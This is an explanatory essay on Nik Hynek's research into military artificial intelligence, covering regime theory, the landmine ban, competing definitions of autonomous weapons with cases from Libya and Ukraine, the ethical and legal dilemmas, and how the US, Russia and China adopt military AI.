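# Nik Hynek on the Militarization of Artificial Intelligence and Its Regulation

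## Nik Hynek and his theory of how weapons come to be restricted

Nik Hynek is a professor of security studies at Charles University in Prague. He studies how states come to ban or limit weapons, and since 2018 his work has included weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI). He holds a doctorate in security studies and international politics from the University of Bradford, according to the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies at Columbia University, where he was once a visiting scholar. Much of his early work dealt with human security, the idea that security policy should protect individual people and not only states. This led him to disarmament. At Charles University he now leads a research centre on the "human-machine nexus" and what it means for international order.

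He has done most of his work on military AI with Anzhelika Solovyeva, a lecturer in strategic studies in the same department. They published *Going Beyond the "Killer Robots" Debate* in 2018, followed by two books, the second of which was *Militarizing Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Hynek had developed the theory behind this work earlier and on his own, largely from cases unrelated to AI, especially landmines.

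### Autonomous weapons and humanitarian arms control

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. For example, a crew might launch a drone over the front, and the drone would find a vehicle, classify it as hostile and destroy it without anyone approving that strike. Hynek and Solovyeva use a narrower definition, but this one is enough to follow the politics.

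States discuss limits on such weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. States add protocols to it, each covering one kind of weapon. According to PIR Center's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament*, the treaty combines humanitarian concerns with arms control, and states have used it since 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. Such weapons also fall under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law on conduct in war. IHL obliges armies, whatever weapons they use, to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain. An arms treaty can go further and ban a weapon altogether.

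Humanitarian arms control restricts weapons because of what they do to people, whereas older arms control mostly tried to keep rival powers from fighting. Its successes include a 1995 protocol to the CCW that bans lasers designed to blind. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium traces the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines to a civil society campaign against a weapon that was said to kill someone every 20 minutes. The next treaty covered cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Many of these bombs fail to explode and lie in the ground like mines. Docherty (2010), in *Ending Civilian Suffering*, counts 107 states that adopted this convention in 2008 and takes this as proof that the landmine treaty was not an exception.

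Hynek thinks that explaining these bans by humanitarian concern leaves out most of the politics, though he does not deny that the weapons caused suffering or that the campaigners were sincere. Denise Garcia (2015) offers the humanitarian explanation in *Humanitarian Security Regimes*, which defines such arrangements as driven by "altruistic imperatives".

### Four kinds of power

International relations scholars use "regime" to mean the rules, norms and institutions by which states jointly restrain themselves. A security regime covers weapons and war. In *Regime Theory as IR Theory*, Hynek (2017) sorted the scholarship on regimes into three waves. He noted that most of it came from people who study economics or the environment, and comparatively little from people who study security.

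The earliest wave of regime theory treated states as calculating actors with settled preferences. It held that states accept rules because rules reduce uncertainty and make bargaining easier. Hynek thinks the best criticism came from Susan Strange, who objected in 1982 that "regime" essentially means rule and authority, but theorists had made it mean consensus. James Keeley made a similar point by applying the standard definition of a regime to the Mongol and Athenian empires, neither of which was a group of equals solving a shared problem.

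A second wave of scholars, from around 1990, added knowledge to the explanation. They argued that networks of scientists could change how governments understood a problem, and so what governments wanted. Hynek objects that these scholars still treated ideas as one more variable. Scholars in the third wave studied how the categories themselves had come about. Richard Price, writing on chemical weapons, and Nina Tannenwald, writing on nuclear ones, asked why some weapons had come to count as deterrents when others had not. Calculations of national interest can't explain this because they already assume which weapons count as deterrents. Hynek sympathises with this third wave, though he ended by calling for an eclectic approach with power at the centre.

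*Theorizing international security regimes* (Hynek, 2018) begins by redefining a regime as an intertwined set of arguments about what is acceptable, political structures, and actors. The structures can be anarchies, where nobody is in charge, or hierarchies, where some actors stand above others. They can also be heterarchies, where rank depends on the matter at hand, so a country with a modest army may still lead a treaty negotiation. Regimes distribute privileges, place actors in relations that may later be reversed, and set or shift the limits of legal obligation.

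The next step is to ask which kinds of power are at work in the tangle. Hynek names four: productive, structural, institutional and compulsory. They are the same four that Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall set out in 2005, in an article called "Power in International Politics", though Hynek lists them in the opposite order. Barnett and Duvall derived them from two questions. Does power work through dealings between actors who already exist as such, or does it make the actors what they are? And does it work directly, or at a distance? Each combination of answers gives one kind of power:

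- Compulsory power is direct control over another actor. A state threatens, pays or punishes another into doing something it would otherwise not do.
- Institutional power works at a distance, through rules and procedures. Whoever benefits from a voting rule or an agenda can shape the outcome without threatening anybody.
- Structural power lies in positions that exist only in relation to each other, as with master and slave. The position fixes what an actor is able to do and also, to a large extent, what it takes its interests to be.
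- Productive power works through shared meanings. It settles what counts as a weapon or a victim, and who counts as an expert.

Researchers using this approach then examine how these powers combine in a given case, without assuming beforehand that one dominates. In 2018 Hynek and his colleagues applied it in *Global Prohibition Security Regimes*, a special issue of the journal *International Politics* with articles on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, small arms, drugs and cyberweapons. Hynek contributed a second article of his own, on morality and progress in humanitarian prohibitions.

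Hynek and Solovyeva develop the theory at book length in *The Logic of Humanitarian Arms Control and Disarmament* (2020). The book starts with the security regimes of the nineteenth century, covers landmines, cluster munitions, small arms and nuclear weapons, and ends with a chapter on "killer robots". It takes a harder line on older theory than Hynek did in 2018, when he wanted to balance eclecticism against the need for one organising device. He and Solovyeva now propose to abandon conventional regime analysis completely. Keith Krause, a scholar of arms control who endorsed the book, read it as a challenge to the "naive optimism" of those who promote humanitarian disarmament.

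### The landmine ban, sorted by power

Hynek first told the landmine story while he was a doctoral candidate, in *Humanitarian Arms Control, Symbiotic Functionalism and the Concept of Middlepowerhood*. He had not yet adopted the four powers and instead used Michel Foucault's idea of governmentality, which concerns the reasoning behind how governments govern and the people they enlist to help. The facts he gathered still fit fairly easily under the four powers, and sorting them that way shows what the scheme can be used to identify.

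Productive power comes first in time. In 1992 charities that cleared mines and treated the injured founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. They argued that mines violate the duties of distinction and proportionality. The campaign turned landmines from a military subject, on which soldiers were the experts, into a humanitarian one, on which deminers, doctors and survivors were. In Canada the Liberal Party won the 1993 election on a programme that called for a broader definition of security. By 1995 an umbrella group, Mines Action Canada, was attending government meetings, where it more or less taught officials to see landmines its way. In a spring 1996 poll, 73 per cent of Canadians favoured a total ban, compared with 22 per cent of Americans.

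Structural power explains why this could happen in the 1990s and hardly before. During the Cold War, countries like Canada and Norway followed the United States on military questions. When the two blocs dissolved, these "middle powers" had room to lead on issues they chose, and they valued a reputation for doing so. Hynek notes rather dryly that Canadian governments had used the label "middle power" for quite different policies since the 1940s. Lloyd Axworthy, who became foreign minister in January 1996, used it again to make a radical kind of diplomacy look traditional.

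The campaign then ran into institutional power. Canada took its proposal for a total ban to the CCW review conference that opened in 1995. Any change there required unanimity, and the conference did not admit non-governmental organisations to the negotiations, though Canada got around this by putting campaigners on its own delegation. The conference only tightened the existing protocol on mines. Axworthy and like-minded governments, including Norway, Austria and Mexico, responded by setting up the Ottawa Process, a separate track outside the UN that only states wanting a ban would join. One official told Hynek that Canada had two million Canadian dollars to run it and spent the money on conferences and meetings. In September 1997 Norway gave the campaign an official seat in the negotiations, the first time a non-governmental organisation had held one in arms control. That December, 122 governments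 signed the treaty.

Compulsory power barely appears. Nobody forced Canada's hand, and Canada could not force anyone else's. The United States, Russia and China stayed out.

Hynek concluded that journalists and academics had misread the case as a victory of global civil society over states. Governments had let the campaigners in, paid for much of their work and chosen the venue, and the campaigners had supplied knowledge in return. He called this a symbiosis, and in a Czech article on non-governmental organisations and human security he went on to attack the belief that such organisations play an emancipatory role. His evidence calls for some caution because it includes interviews in Ottawa in 2006 with campaigners and officials who had good reason to remember the partnership as a happy one. But the sequence of events supports his main point, since a minister, not the campaign, took the talks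 out of the UN.

### Applying the scheme to autonomous weapons

Landmines led to a treaty, so a closer parallel to autonomous weapons is a case where no treaty emerged. Stevens (2018), in *Cyberweapons*, used the same four powers to explain why no global regime exists for malicious software that states use against each other's networks. He found productive power in the Tallinn Manual, in which experts convened under NATO's auspices set out how existing law applies to cyber operations. He found structural power in American involvement in the markets for cyberweapons and institutional power in the technologies of the internet. He read diplomatic talk of sovereignty as a cover for compulsory power. In his account, these four powers together prevented a unified approach.

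In *Operations of Power in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Hynek and Solovyeva (2021) examined an unresolved case, since no global regime banned the technology. Efforts to establish one had intensified, but so had resistance, including from coalitions of states formed to block them. The article treats ethics and law as two social structures that weaponized AI both becomes embedded in and changes, whereas the usual view places them outside the technology, as standards for judging it. If Hynek and Solovyeva are right, autonomous weapons may already have changed those standards by the time anyone applies them. In their abstract, they refer to the "prospects and limitations" of an emerging regulatory framework and predict neither a ban nor a failure.

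The abstract also does not parcel out the subject among the four powers. The definitions suggest roughly how the parcels would fall:

- The ethical argument belongs mostly to productive power. To call a weapon a "killer robot" is already to say what kind of thing it is, and a state that describes the same machine as a more precise missile is competing over the same ground.
- Law is partly productive too, since whether existing IHL already covers these weapons depends on how one describes them. It is also institutional, because written obligations come out of particular forums with particular rules.
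- The push for a ban goes through the CCW, where states decide by consensus. A handful of objectors can stop a treaty there without threatening anyone, just as they could with landmines in 1996.
- The blocking states are where structural power seems to matter most. A government that expects to lead in military AI and one that expects to face it on the battlefield will hardly see the same interests at stake. Compulsory power would enter if a strong state leaned on a weaker one to drop its support for a treaty.

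Hynek's theory starts from regimes among states, which makes companies harder to place in it. Vincent (2023), in *In Corporate We Trust*, a master's thesis at Central European University, builds directly on Hynek and Solovyeva's article and identifies this gap. Civilian technology firms make much of the AI on which autonomous weapons depend. In 2017, more than a hundred leaders of AI and robotics companies also signed an open letter to the CCW warning of a "third revolution in warfare". Vincent therefore looks for compulsory, structural and productive power in the firms themselves. This reads as an extension of the theory, because the definitions of the four powers don't limit them to governments.

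### What the approach adds, and how hard it is to test

An explanation based only on state interests is a serious rival to Hynek's theory. It predicts fairly well which states signed the landmine ban, since mines were of limited use to most of those that signed, and several of the strongest military powers kept theirs. For autonomous weapons, it predicts that the states with the most to gain from them will refuse restrictions.

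An account that takes interests as given can't easily explain why the Canadian government changed its position on landmines within about three years. Hynek's history gives no sign that its military needs had changed. Different people were briefing the officials, and the officials' understanding of what a landmine was had changed, but this kind of account has to begin after those changes. It also explains little about the role of venue, since the same governments, with much the same interests, failed to get a ban in one forum and got it in another.

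A less obvious gain is that restricting one thing can make another more respectable, which an analyst who only asks which states got their way will tend to miss. In *Powers of the Gun*, Bourne (2018) gives the example of small arms, which are involved in roughly 200,000 killings a year. He argues that the UN's 2001 programme of action, by targeting the illicit trade, legitimates the trade that states authorise. That legal trade grew from $2.38 billion to $4.63 billion in the following decade. The figures don't show that the programme caused the growth, but they do show that a weapons agreement can do little to restrain the weapon. A treaty that prohibited a few extreme designs of autonomous weapon might similarly legitimate all the others.

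Bourne also made the sharpest objection, in the same special issue that launched the approach. He argues that analysts who sort power into types use power to explain outcomes but never explain where the power came from. In practice the kinds of power produce one another, although Barnett and Duvall meant their categories to be mutually exclusive. The consensus rule in Geneva, for example, is institutional power, but it presumably survives because strong states like it, which sounds structural. Bourne would rather trace how powers form during a dispute, and he asks how it became possible to disagree about small arms globally. The question is interesting, though his alternative looks even harder to test than the approach he criticises.

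Hynek's scheme is hard to test because it uses the same four powers to explain both a treaty on landmines and the lack of one on cyberweapons. If the outcomes had been reversed, an analyst could probably have used the four headings to explain them just as well. To predict anything, the scheme would need a rule for which power prevails when they conflict, and its definitions don't include one. Hynek might reply that he never meant it to predict. In his 2017 article he praises scholarship that uses theory as a set of tools for exposing power where nobody expects it, and he notes, without much enthusiasm, that Price and Tannenwald still felt obliged to test their accounts against a null hypothesis.

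Parts of the theory can still be tested. If the CCW's rules are blocking a treaty, moving the talks elsewhere should produce one, as it did with landmines. If structural power keeps the leading military states out, the new treaty should lack their signatures, as the landmine treaty does. An interest-based account would also imply that these states won't sign, but it would give less reason to expect the change of venue to matter.

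Rosert and Sauer, in *How not to stop the killer robots*, try a more conventional test. They compare autonomous weapons with blinding lasers and landmines on features of the issue, the actors and the institutions. They conclude that the campaign for a ban copied its strategy from earlier successes that the new case does not resemble. Both comparison cases ended in a ban, which limits what the study can show about failed attempts. Cyberweapons, which Stevens discusses, would be a natural third case.

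## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and the disputes about its use

Autonomous weapons are harder to identify than landmines, which campaigners could physically show people when they called for a ban. The US Department of Defense adopted the usual broad definition of autonomous weapons in 2012. Read literally, it includes the Phalanx, a gun that already defends US warships, although the dispute is about a preventive ban on new weapons.

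Solovyeva and Hynek therefore defined autonomous weapons much more narrowly in their 2018 article. A weapon had to be fully autonomous, meaning that it could work without human control or supervision in open and changing surroundings, and could choose targets and fire on its own. It also had to be usable for attack and rest on advances in AI, possibly including machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data. This definition excluded defensive guns because they fire within tight limits of place and time, mostly at objects. Solovyeva and Hynek accepted that no weapon yet met these conditions, so in 2018 both sides were arguing about forecasts.

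### Two scales instead of one threshold

A threshold like this is hard to apply because real weapons have only some of the properties. Solovyeva and Hynek (2023) instead sorted weapons on two scales in *When stigmatization does not work*.

One scale measures how much of the kill chain, the sequence of detecting, tracking and engaging a target, a weapon completes by itself. A Reaper drone can navigate alone, but a person decides when it fires, so its autonomy only supports the attack. At the far end of the scale, a weapon carries out the whole sequence, and the authors separate weapons meant for objects from those meant for people. The other scale runs from scripted autonomy, where the weapon follows a plan fixed in advance, to behaviour based on awareness of the situation, adaptation and learning.

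An anti-personnel landmine completes the kill chain on its own and kills people, but it follows a very crude script, exploding when someone steps on it. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, can circle for hours until it detects a radar signal, then dives onto the radar. It is also scripted, because people fix its settings and search area beforehand. The authors class its attack as autonomous but non-lethal because it targets radars.

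South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun, designed for the demilitarized zone on the border with the North, treats any person it detects there as a target. It reportedly uses movement detectors and thermal imaging to lock on to human-sized shapes. It hardly needs to tell soldiers from civilians, because nobody may enter the zone. The authors call it the most significant precursor to autonomous weapons but place it at the scripted end of the spectrum.

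To count as autonomous in the 2023 sense, a weapon must "select" a human target, "decide" to engage it, attack without a human interface, and do more than follow a script (quotation marks in the original). The same work cites an experiment in which engineers trained a system on 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without, then tested it on a hundred new ones. The system did very well, but people had decided that it should look for tanks.

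The Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, is the hardest of the four weapons to classify. If the reports about it are right, it belongs at the far end of both scales. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya named it among weapons programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, and news outlets reported that one had hunted down a person in March 2020. Its manufacturer, STM, denies that it can strike autonomously and says a human stays in the loop. It is difficult to check afterwards which mode a drone was in, and manufacturers may play down a capability to avoid moral criticism or exaggerate it to win customers. Solovyeva and Hynek suspect that STM may have played it down, but they don't settle the matter. Their caution seems right, since the words they quote from the panel describe how the drones were programmed and do not establish that one killed anybody on its own.

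### A test case from 2026

The Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses against Russian supply lines, is better documented publicly. An officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov explained how it works in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. Each unit takes a section of road, intelligence staff rank the kinds of vehicle to hit, and the unit sends drones out in "hunting mode". The AI can recognise a type of target and engage it without an operator, but Azov's policy is for the operator to decide, because Azov does not want to rely too much on AI.

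Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites a defence source who said that many Hornets were launched within three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. This doesn't show how often a person approved the target. The manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, presents itself as more restrained than Azov's account of the drone suggests. A source close to the company told Rozouvan (2026), in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*, that it does not support fully autonomous target selection or engagement. The source was discussing another of the company's drones, but stated this as company policy.

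The Hornet's position on the kill-chain scale therefore depends on its crew's orders that day. Under the 2023 definition, which is based on what a weapon can do, the Hornet completes the chain alone. The other scale gives a less clear answer because it doesn't distinguish software that engineers train before launch, like the tank detector, from software that keeps adjusting itself in use. The Hornet's recognition system is presumably like the tank detector, and neither the officer nor Rozouvan describes it learning in flight. If prior training is enough, the Hornet qualifies, at least when it attacks a truck with a driver inside.

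The driver exposes a bigger problem with the scales, which classify an engagement as lethal or non-lethal by the weapon's intended target. The Harpy therefore counts as "non-lethal" even if people are standing next to the radar it attacks. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026). It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. By the reasoning applied to the Harpy, this engagement was non-lethal because the intended target was the tanks.

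A definition built on behaviour avoids that result. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, propose extra oversight for what they call AI-LAWS, or AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems. A system qualifies if it meets two criteria:

- It cannot function without machine learning or similar AI methods, and these bring risks of their own, such as misidentified targets or worse performance in unfamiliar terrain.
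- The AI contributes to decisions about lethal force, or advises on them, with some degree of autonomy. A human may or may not be supervising.

Applied to the same weapons, the two definitions give different results:

| Weapon | Autonomous weapon on the 2023 scales? | AI-LAWS on the 2025 criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine | No, mechanical script | No, no AI |
| Harpy | No, scripted and meant for radars | No, simple and predictable tracking |
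| SGR-A1 | No, a scripted precursor | No, if it has only motion and heat sensors |
| Reaper with AI object recognition | No, a person decides to fire | Yes |
| Kargu-2 | Uncertain | Yes |
| Hornet | Probably, with the operator out of the loop | Yes |

The 2025 criteria make the Kargu-2 easy to classify because the classification doesn't depend on which mode it was in. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also object to thresholds such as "full autonomy" because these exclude most of the systems already in use, an objection that applies to the 2018 definition. Their own criteria are very broad, however, and their examples include Project Maven, a US command and targeting system that fires nothing itself. This breadth makes sense for deciding what to test and audit, but it would be a strange basis for a ban, which has been the main subject of the dispute that Solovyeva and Hynek study.

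### The dilemmas

In their 2018 article, Solovyeva and Hynek collected arguments from ethicists, lawyers, roboticists and military writers and arranged them under six dilemmas, each with a case against autonomous weapons followed by a reply. They say they are not taking sides, so the claims below belong to the writers they cite. One dilemma is about strategy: some writers fear arms races and accidental wars, while others hope machines would make war rarer or less bloody. The other five concern the consequences of using the weapons.

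Critics argue that autonomous weapons are unpredictable whether they follow fixed rules or learn. Patrick Lin and his co-authors argue that nobody can write rules for every eventuality in war, and that a machine with rigid rules may do horrible things when something unforeseen happens. Software that learns copes better with surprises, but nobody can be sure in advance what it will learn. Noel Sharkey adds that when two hostile machines meet, each running software unknown to the other side, the outcome is scientifically impossible to predict.

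Defenders reply that weapons have malfunctioned since the catapult, and that frightened soldiers are unpredictable too. Tim McFarland, a legal scholar, goes further and argues that the machine doesn't choose anything, because it runs a program and the programmer made the choice beforehand. This is true, but it does little to address the concern about unpredictability, because people can write a program without knowing what it will do.

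Experience in Ukraine gives the worry some support. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Smart weapons* that one of its AI platforms detects 70 per cent of the enemy equipment visible in video streams. The ministry gives no rate for false detections, such as mistaking a tractor for a tank, which is a more serious error than missing a tank.

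**Dehumanized killing decisions.** Peter Asaro argues that the law of war is incomplete and needs interpretation, and that human judgement about a situation goes beyond any fixed system of rules. A combatant who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and recognizing such a combatant takes some understanding. Soldiers can also feel pity and refuse an illegal order.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin answers that people have a "rather dismal record" of ethical behaviour in battle. Machines don't get tired or want revenge. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher adds that a soldier's capacity for mercy makes no difference if the soldier never shows any. Some defenders also claim that a machine programmed never to break the laws of war could not break them.

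The two sides disagree partly about facts. Arkin's case depends on machines making fewer unlawful mistakes than soldiers, which is measurable in principle. Asaro considers killing without human reason and compassion wrong in itself, whatever the error rate.

**Depersonalized enemies.** Srđan Korać fears that autonomous weapons will complete a process that drones began, in which the enemy loses every human attribute and becomes an object. A programmer decides in advance how the weapon will treat a whole category of people, so no one considers the particular person it kills. Christof Heyns, who reported on the subject as a UN special rapporteur, described such people as "eligible for mechanized targeting".

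Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that war has been impersonal for a long time. Artillery crews fire at people they can't see, and it makes no difference to the person under fire whether the weapon has a crew. Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons, sees nothing dignified about death by machine gun either. This answers the complaint about distance well, but it is weaker against the complaint about categories, because an artillery crew still fires at a certain place on a certain day, with some idea of who is there. A landmine is a better comparison, since whoever lays it makes a general decision about anyone who steps on it, but defenders of autonomous weapons may not welcome that precedent.

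**Humans and machines fighting together.** Robert Sparrow argues that robots can endanger soldiers on their own side. A government may start a war expecting machines to win it, then have to send people when the machines fail. Robots can cost from $100,000 to several million dollars, so commanders may risk lives to recover them, and some soldiers become attached enough to their robots to take that risk without being ordered to. Lin and his co-authors suggest that a robot with cameras could also damage trust within a squad, because its members would know it was recording them.

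The obvious reply is that armies build unmanned weapons to keep their people out of danger. Arkin also expects less psychological damage among troops, and others point out that exhausted soldiers, too, shoot their own side by mistake. The point about recovering expensive robots is out of date for the drones that now matter most in Ukraine. The Azov officer described them to TWZ as "quite cheap", and nobody retrieves a drone that is meant to crash. Over-reliance is still a concern, and Azov gives it as the reason for keeping an operator in the loop.

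**Law and responsibility.** Critics doubt that a machine can apply distinction and proportionality, which require judgements of value and context. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to review the legality of new weapons, but critics also doubt that inspectors could catch the problem, because a state could change the software back within minutes of an inspection. Defenders answer that autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful, that aircrews and artillery face the same difficulties, and that lawyers should judge each system case by case.

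The harder problem is the "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias used in a 2004 article on learning machines. An autonomous weapon might do something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The designer, manufacturer, procurement officer and commander would each have controlled only part of what happened, so there would be either too many people to blame or none. Punishing the machine would achieve nothing, because it cannot suffer and its punishment would not deter other machines. The counter-argument is that people remain responsible for what the weapon does because a person always launches it, even without picking the specific target.

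The deaths in Zaporizhzhia illustrate the disagreement. The drone's operators had chosen a kind of target, and the drone flew with no link to them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted when a weapon kills unforeseeably and unobserved. The same article reports the opposing view that whoever deploys a weapon remains responsible for the consequences, including for the precautions taken beforehand. The two positions can be compatible. The operators may have broken their duty to verify the target without intending the deaths, in which case there was a violation but perhaps no crime for which a court could convict anyone.

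Better forensics would narrow the gap only a little. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found an Nvidia computing module and unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage, and could read the code that defined what the drone searched for. This evidence helps establish what people built and why it flew where it did, but it can't show that anybody meant to kill those three people. Holding the component manufacturer responsible would be harder still. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that the module is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets.

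### Reading across the pairs

Defenders of autonomous weapons answer objections about unpredictability, killing decisions, depersonalization and law in the same way, by comparing the machine with real soldiers and existing weapons instead of an ideal soldier. Much of the debate is therefore about which comparison to use, though this is hard to see when reading only one contributor.

The layout is less neutral than Solovyeva and Hynek intended. The reply always comes second, and in those four dilemmas they put part of it under a heading that calls the case against the weapons "biased framing", a label they never use for the other side. They also deliberately separate arguments from the people who made them, to compare claims rather than groups of people. As a result, they cite Scharre both for the image of autonomous weapons as soulless killers and for the claim that a lawfully programmed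 machine could not break the law. A reader can't tell which of these he believes, or whether he was only reporting what others say.

The two sides also sometimes have different weapons in mind. Some of the fears about unpredictability concern a superintelligent weapon that sets its own goals and rewrites its own rules, while many of the hopes about lawful conduct concern one that does exactly what its programmers told it. No single weapon could justify both these fears and these hopes. The 2023 scales would have helped separate the two cases, because rigid rules are mainly a problem at the scripted end and unexpected learning is a problem at the other.

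The layout mostly lacks any check on whether an argument in one dilemma survives the arguments in another. For example, the claim that a machine programmed to obey the laws of war cannot break them holds only if the machine reliably recognises what it is looking at, which critics question under the dilemma of unpredictability. A weapon could follow the rule "never fire at a medic" without exception and still kill a medic it had classified as a soldier.

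Researchers at the US company Vals AI found that leading AI systems marked civilians, medical personnel and ambulances as strike targets, according to Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026). One comparison covered 14 systems and used an AI-generated picture, so it is weak evidence about software designed for a particular weapon, but it does count against assuming that recognition is a solved problem. Solovyeva and Hynek knew that their dilemmas were linked in ways like this but, citing lack of space, left the links to later research.

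## How great powers adopt military AI, and what it does to stability

The dilemma about strategy depends more than the other five on what rival states are buying. Hynek and Solovyeva took up that subject in *Militarizing Artificial Intelligence*. In its abstract, they ask how to think about the AI revolution in warfare and how to assess the way people have handled it so far.

The book came out in July 2022 and has two parts of three chapters each. The first part covers military change, with chapters on the idea of a military revolution, on the make-up of the technology, and on the United States, Russia and China. The second part is about autonomous weapons and, judging by its chapter titles, covers the same subjects as three of Hynek and Solovyeva's articles: the six dilemmas, the campaign for a ban, and the kinds of power at work in regulation. "Militarizing" AI has a wide meaning here,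 which includes an army using software to plan supplies or run a war game as well as putting it in a missile.

### Whether AI is a military revolution

Hynek and Solovyeva begin by arguing that AI does not exist in any complete form and that the term covers many techniques for mimicking human abilities, including machine learning, computer vision and the merging of data from several sensors. Armies use these techniques in weapons, battlefield networks, surveillance, logistics and war games. Hynek and Solovyeva call the combined change the "AI-RMA".

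A revolution in military affairs (RMA) is a change in technology, organisation and doctrine large enough to alter how wars are fought. The idea goes back to Soviet military thinkers of the 1970s and 1980s, who wrote about "military-technical" revolutions. Later theorists gave more weight to doctrine and organisation. Hynek and Solovyeva apply the framework to AI because other writers so often call AI a revolution, and they want to find out whether AI fits the concept. They also hope to bring the theory closer to reality.

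The theorists they review all agree that technology alone doesn't make a revolution, but disagree about how much it matters. Andrew Krepinevich thinks it is necessary, but that an army must also change how it operates and how it is organised. Williamson Murray thinks it is rarely decisive. Colin Gray looks at six "contexts" of change, including politics, economics and geography. An army that bought Ukraine's Hornet drones without copying how Azov organises its units and intelligence staff around them, for example, would presumably get less out of them.

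Theorists also disagree about how to tell that a revolution has happened. Most hold that a revolution changes the character of war but not its nature, which remains organised violence for political ends, full of chance and confusion. Clifford Rogers suggests checking whether armies that took part in the revolution easily defeat those that did not. This test is hard to apply when both sides adopt a technology at about the same time, as Russia and Ukraine have with AI-guided drones.

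Hynek and Solovyeva add that scholars rarely study failed or incomplete revolutions, which makes false positives likely. This worry is serious because strategists have expected several revolutions from information technology since the 1980s, and none fully achieved its aims, which exceeded the technology, budgets and military capabilities of the time. Three years after the book appeared, an article from the "Carol I" National Defense University in Bucharest, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), still treated an AI-driven revolution as a possibility.

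Hynek and Solovyeva's own contribution is to describe autonomous weapons as "multi-layered composite systems", in which evolutionary and revolutionary changes interact in a non-linear way. On this view, an autonomous weapon is a combination of technologies rather than a single invention. For example, an attack drone's airframe and explosive charge may change little from one model to the next while its cameras improve steadily, and then a software update lets it find targets by itself. The drone's development would look evolutionary judged by its airframe alone, but might look revolutionary judged by its software. A small change in one layer can also transform what the whole weapon does, which is presumably what "non-linear" means here.

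The book has attracted little published discussion, and no review of it seems to have appeared in English or Czech. Hunter, Albert and colleagues wrote in *The military application of artificial intelligence technology* (2023) that scholars still lacked a precise understanding of how the major powers' militaries were applying AI, then examined the same three countries as the book. Puranen and Kukkola, who compare Chinese and Russian thinking about military AI, cite ten earlier works on the subject, including one by Solovyeva from 2024, but not the book.

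### What the powers are racing for

Hynek and Solovyeva devote the longest chapter of the book's first part to the United States, Russia and China. In their 2023 article, they use examples from all three countries to argue that an AI arms race is not necessarily a race for autonomous weapons. The great powers' growing military budgets and research may therefore not be going into the weapons that campaigners oppose, although the book's abstract could leave that impression by contrasting this investment with the advocates and scientists who want a ban.

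The American F-35 fighter uses AI to merge separate pieces of intelligence into one picture for the pilot. China planned to give its nuclear submarines decision-support software that would reduce the mental burden on commanding officers. In both cases AI enhances a supporting function, and a person still decides whether to fire.

The Russian examples go further. Russia's aerospace forces tested a control system that would combine several kinds of air-defence missile with early-warning radars, analyse the situation in real time and recommend which weapons to use. Bylina, a Russian electronic-warfare system, would recognise targets such as radars and communication systems, choose how to suppress them and give orders to individual jamming stations. AI does control the application of force here, but Solovyeva and Hynek class Bylina as non-lethal because it jams equipment and does not shoot at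 people.

Solovyeva and Hynek also describe a system that does fit the popular fear, a fire-control module presented by the Kalashnikov Group, a Russian arms maker. The module is supposed to distinguish people from machines, decide which to shoot first and with how many rounds, and steer its fire away from civilians. Solovyeva and Hynek advise caution about such reports and note that, judging by the company's video, a person has to activate the module.

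They claim only that military AI does not have to mean lethal autonomy, and a handful of examples is enough to establish that. But the examples can't show how much of the spending goes to supporting roles. Most of them also come from reports from 2017 and 2018 about what a system was going to do, so they are better evidence of what the three governments wanted than of what their forces had.

Other research broadly agrees with them. Thornton and Miron (2020), in *Towards the 'Third Revolution in Military Affairs'*, wrote that Western militaries saw AI mainly as an aid to tactics, whereas Russia's saw its greatest use in information warfare, including cyber operations, against rival states. They called this an arms race, though neither side was mainly pursuing autonomous weapons. Political leaders have tended to describe their goals in even broader terms. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Belfer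 Center, 2025), a white paper on AI in crisis diplomacy, opens with statements by Vladimir Putin, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. All three talk about leadership or self-reliance in AI as a whole, without mentioning weapons.

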